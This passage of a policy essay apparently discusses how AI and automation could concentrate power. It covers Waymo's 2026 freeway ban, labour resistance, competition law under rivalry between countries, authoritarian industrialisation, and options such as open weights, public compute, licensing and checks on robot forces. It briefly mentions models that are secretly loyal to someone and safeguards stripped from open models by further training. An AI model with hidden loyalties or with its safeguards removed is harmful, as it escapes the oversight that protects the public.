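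Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Regulators acted anyway because the same mistake kept happening. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, records that Waymo cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix five times on one day in April. Waymo paused freeway driving in May over construction zones, recalled its cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Cars that run the same software make the same mistakes and lose permission together. After California's order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

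But the order covered only part of Waymo's business. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the cars kept running normally on city streets. Three months earlier, California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) had approved the safety plan for a large expansion. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the Department of Motor Vehicles had approved the same expansion in November 2025, so getting through both regulators took almost nine months. Waymo used some of that time itself, since it wrote the safety plan in January.

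Licensing has not kept the driverless-car industry dispersed. Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, presumably mainly because Waymo runs most of the cars. The rules also apply mostly where machines operate around the public, so a driverless lorry that stays on a mine's private road doesn't need permission to use a freeway.

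Liability works more gradually. Owners who have to pay for the damage their robots do will test them for longer before using them. This applies to large and small owners alike, but a small firm that one accident could bankrupt may not find an insurer. Liability could therefore favour large owners unless small firms can get cheap insurance.

### Workers and slow adopters

Labour organisations usually fight over how fast employers may automate. In early 2025 dockworkers on the American east coast won a contract that limits job-replacing automation until 2030. Their leverage comes from being able to close the ports, so it shrinks as automation spreads elsewhere, for instance to foreign ports that take over some of the trade.

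Trucking is a rare case in which organised workers are also small owners. Many American truck drivers own their vehicles, and their association opposes looser rules for driverless trucks. A federal regulator recently let such trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab when they stop beside a highway. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the association's magazine Land Line, says that the driverless truck company Aurora plans to have 30,000 trucks on American highways by 2030. If those trucks replaced owner-drivers, one company would take over from thousands of small businesses, so by slowing automation the drivers would also slow the industry's concentration.

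Companies also adopt new technology slowly even when no one opposes it, because they have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and wait for old machines to wear out. This delays automation, but it can also work against centralisation by giving rivals more time to copy the leader. That benefit disappears if only the leader adopts quickly.

### Would rivalry between countries wear the rules away?

Dai argued that countries have competition law because they benefit from it. Monopolies overcharge their customers and have high internal costs, so countries that limit the size of companies do better than those that don't. If AGI removed those internal costs, he argued, large companies would become more efficient, and countries would be under pressure to let companies grow. Inertia might keep the rules in place for a while, but probably not for long.

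Shah thought the rules came mainly from domestic politics. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if competition between countries explained most of them. The history of American competition law supports his view. Defending the bill that became the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, Senator John Sherman told the Senate that people who would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over production. He was appealing to voters' fear of private power, not to competition with Britain or Germany.

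Dai soon accepted that fear of concentrated power would keep up some pressure for such rules, at least in some countries. But he expected the countries that kept the rules to grow more slowly and lose influence.

Recent policy gives each of them some support. In May 2025 the British government told its competition regulator to pay more attention to growth, and that year the regulator blocked no mergers for the first time since 2017. Mondaq's *Antitrust And Competition Technology Year In Review 2025* says it may be too soon to call this a trend, since the numbers depend on which deals companies attempt. In the United States, however, state politicians have acted where the federal government did not. Twelve states sued to block Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. after the Justice Department had closed its investigation. The states settled in return for conditions on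 how the merged company behaves, so the merger went ahead. California has passed its own ban on unlawful monopolies, which takes effect in 2027.

The opposition to data centres shows that voters can act quickly. In a CBS News exit poll at the 2026 midterm elections, large majorities opposed building a data centre in their community. But residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, so they might accept a quiet data centre with its own power supply, whoever owned it.

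The faster industry can grow, the more pressure rivalry puts on these rules. If output doubles every 30 years, a two-year delay leaves a country about 5% behind. If robotic industry doubles every year, the same delay leaves it with a quarter of its rival's industry. Governments that tolerate slow permits now would then risk falling far behind their rivals.

Rivalry between countries would put more pressure on some rules than on others. Slow permits hold back all robot owners, so any country in a race would want to speed them up. A rule that breaks up robot monopolies slows a country's growth only if one owner would produce more than many owners would, and the evidence for that is weak once every owner has loyal AI workers. A country could therefore abolish its permit delays and keep its competition law. Dai's prediction would come true if central control were much more productive, or if leaders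 believed that it was.

### Do authoritarian states build faster?

In their January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. They also considered why twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, which might be enough for military dominance.

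Authoritarian governments might gain such an advantage by overruling town councils on permits. They might also gain one by holding living standards down for longer than elected governments can and putting more of the output into machines. A ruler who fears foreign enemies and depends on a small group of supporters also has more reason to favour heavy industry over consumer goods. Over the past two centuries, autocracies seem to have industrialised faster than democracies, measured by railway freight, energy use, iron and steel production, and manufacturing.

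But faster industrialisation doesn't necessarily mean faster overall growth. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen says in *Playing the long game* that the best recent evidence is that democracies promote higher growth on average. People who believe the opposite tend to cite successful cases, such as Stalin's Soviet Union, the Asian Tigers and now China, and leave out the dictatorships that stayed poor.

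The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, 2025) argues that central control stifles innovation. He accepts that planners can manage standardised work, but thinks they do badly when nobody yet knows which technology will succeed. The Soviet Union put the first person in space but then missed the computer revolution. Japan's car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but about two thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes, and Japan stalled when the centre of innovation moved to software. In the United States, competition law forced IBM to sell software separately from its computers and broke up the telephone company AT&T, which left room for the start-ups that built the internet industry.

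China is his main current example. He writes that the government now steers licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable companies. Officials who must meet patent targets have flooded the registry with low-value patents. The most innovative companies, such as the AI developer DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections, which leaves them vulnerable.

Some of Frey's technical evidence is out of date. He doubted that just making AI models bigger would bring breakthroughs, and pointed out that large language models scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, according to the test's organisers. This progress came from a few very large companies, though they compete with each other. China also remains a difficult example for him, because it is close behind the United States in AI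 and ahead of it in industry.

Frey and the defenders of an authoritarian advantage could both be right, because they have different stages in mind. Inventing a good robot requires many people trying things that might fail. Building 10 million copies of a robot that already works is much closer to the catch-up growth that Frey thinks coordinated economies handled well after 1945. A state that copied the inventions of freer countries could build faster than they did, as long as the designs didn't change too quickly. Democracies can also gain this advantage temporarily, as the United States did when it rationed steel and copper in the Second World War. It gave up those powers afterwards, when it still needed millions of willing workers and soldiers.

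### Is safety a good reason for central control?

Some AI policies would deliberately concentrate control, usually for safety. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who works on AI safety, objects to this in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He worries that the "default path" could be for power to concentrate in a few organisations or in the AI itself, because making AI more capable takes more spending on computing, data and electricity. But he thinks that people, institutions and legislators can still choose how much efficiency and safety to trade for freedom.

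Barak argues that governments have often used real dangers to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance programmes. He thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. He wants developers to invest in safeguards and test whether they work, but thinks that trying to remove every risk would fail and cost people their liberty. He also rejects the idea that a good enough AI could be trusted with control. He argues that the United States did well because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. He doubts that a central authority would hand power back once the danger had passed.

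The reply is that spreading powerful AI also spreads its dangerous uses. A spy could steal secrets, but someone with an AI that can design a pandemic virus might kill millions. If one person in a million would do this, a large country that gave everybody such an AI would have hundreds of attackers. A government can tolerate many small failures more easily than one attack of that kind, so Barak's examples may understate the risk. They would understate it less if the same AI helped defenders as much as attackers. That might happen in computer security, where one fix can protect every copy of a program, but it is less likely in biology, where making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

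However, Barak's demand that nobody should have a monopoly would be met if 20 independent companies, universities and governments controlled the most capable systems and the public used restricted versions. Restricting public access would help limit misuse without reducing the number of independent bodies in control, which is what concentration depends on. Twenty controllers could still collude, but they would be much harder to capture than one.

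### Policies that spread or concentrate control

Open-weight models go furthest in spreading AI. A government or company can't switch off a downloaded model, which protects its users but also means nobody can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further. Open models might not spread much power anyway, since someone can have a free model without owning a robot factory. Vincent and colleagues point out that open models don't help if the best closed models stay well ahead, or if only people with capital can profit from them.

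Shared computing power addresses the shortage of capital. A public data centre could rent time to universities, small firms and local governments at cost. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, its operator could watch for misuse and cut people off. But an operator with that ability could also cut off journalists or political opponents, so much would depend on who appointed the managers and whether users could appeal. A public data centre would also have to be large, and it would depend on the same supplier as everybody else, since Frey puts Nvidia's share of the specialised chips used to train large models at about 92%.

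Licensing would require developers to get a government's permission before they trained or released the most capable models. It could keep reckless developers out and force companies to let inspectors check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone. But the paperwork would burden small developers more than large ones, and Frey lists licensing hurdles among the advantages that established American companies lobby for. The office that issued licences could also reward political loyalty, as he says happens in China. Clear published standards, a right to appeal to a court and licences that cover only the most dangerous capabilities would reduce both problems.

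A single national project would go further and put the most capable AI in one organisation. Supporters could say that it would end the race between companies, make the technology easier to protect from theft and give safety researchers one place to work. But it would also remove competition between the companies, one of the few checks on what any of them can do. Amodei has described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and Barak asks who would rule that country. If the project reported only to a president, the president would rule it.

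An international project could divide control between governments. In a January episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* (2026), Rose Hadshar discussed modelling one on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. Its members would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon, and would vote on how to run it. She also discussed the chance that whoever first develops AGI becomes a de facto world government. Voting rules would matter only if the members could enforce them. If all the computers were in one country, its government could seize them and ignore the vote.

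Rules about who may command automated forces limit power most directly. Two officers have to act together to launch an American nuclear missile from its silo, but the president can give the order without anyone else's consent. Human subordinates might refuse an order even if the rules don't restrain the person giving it. Robot forces would need checks higher up the chain of command. A legislature could require two independent officials to approve any use of robot forces inside the country, divide command between several bodies, and have outside inspectors test whether the machines refuse unlawful orders.

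A defence against drones has only seconds to respond, which is a good reason not to require approval for each shot. But an order to send robots into the capital could wait an hour for a second signature. Limits on forces used for foreign defence would be harder to keep in place, because a government at war would be under pressure to suspend them. Rival states would also struggle to check that each other's forces were under such limits, so each might suspect that it was the only one holding back.
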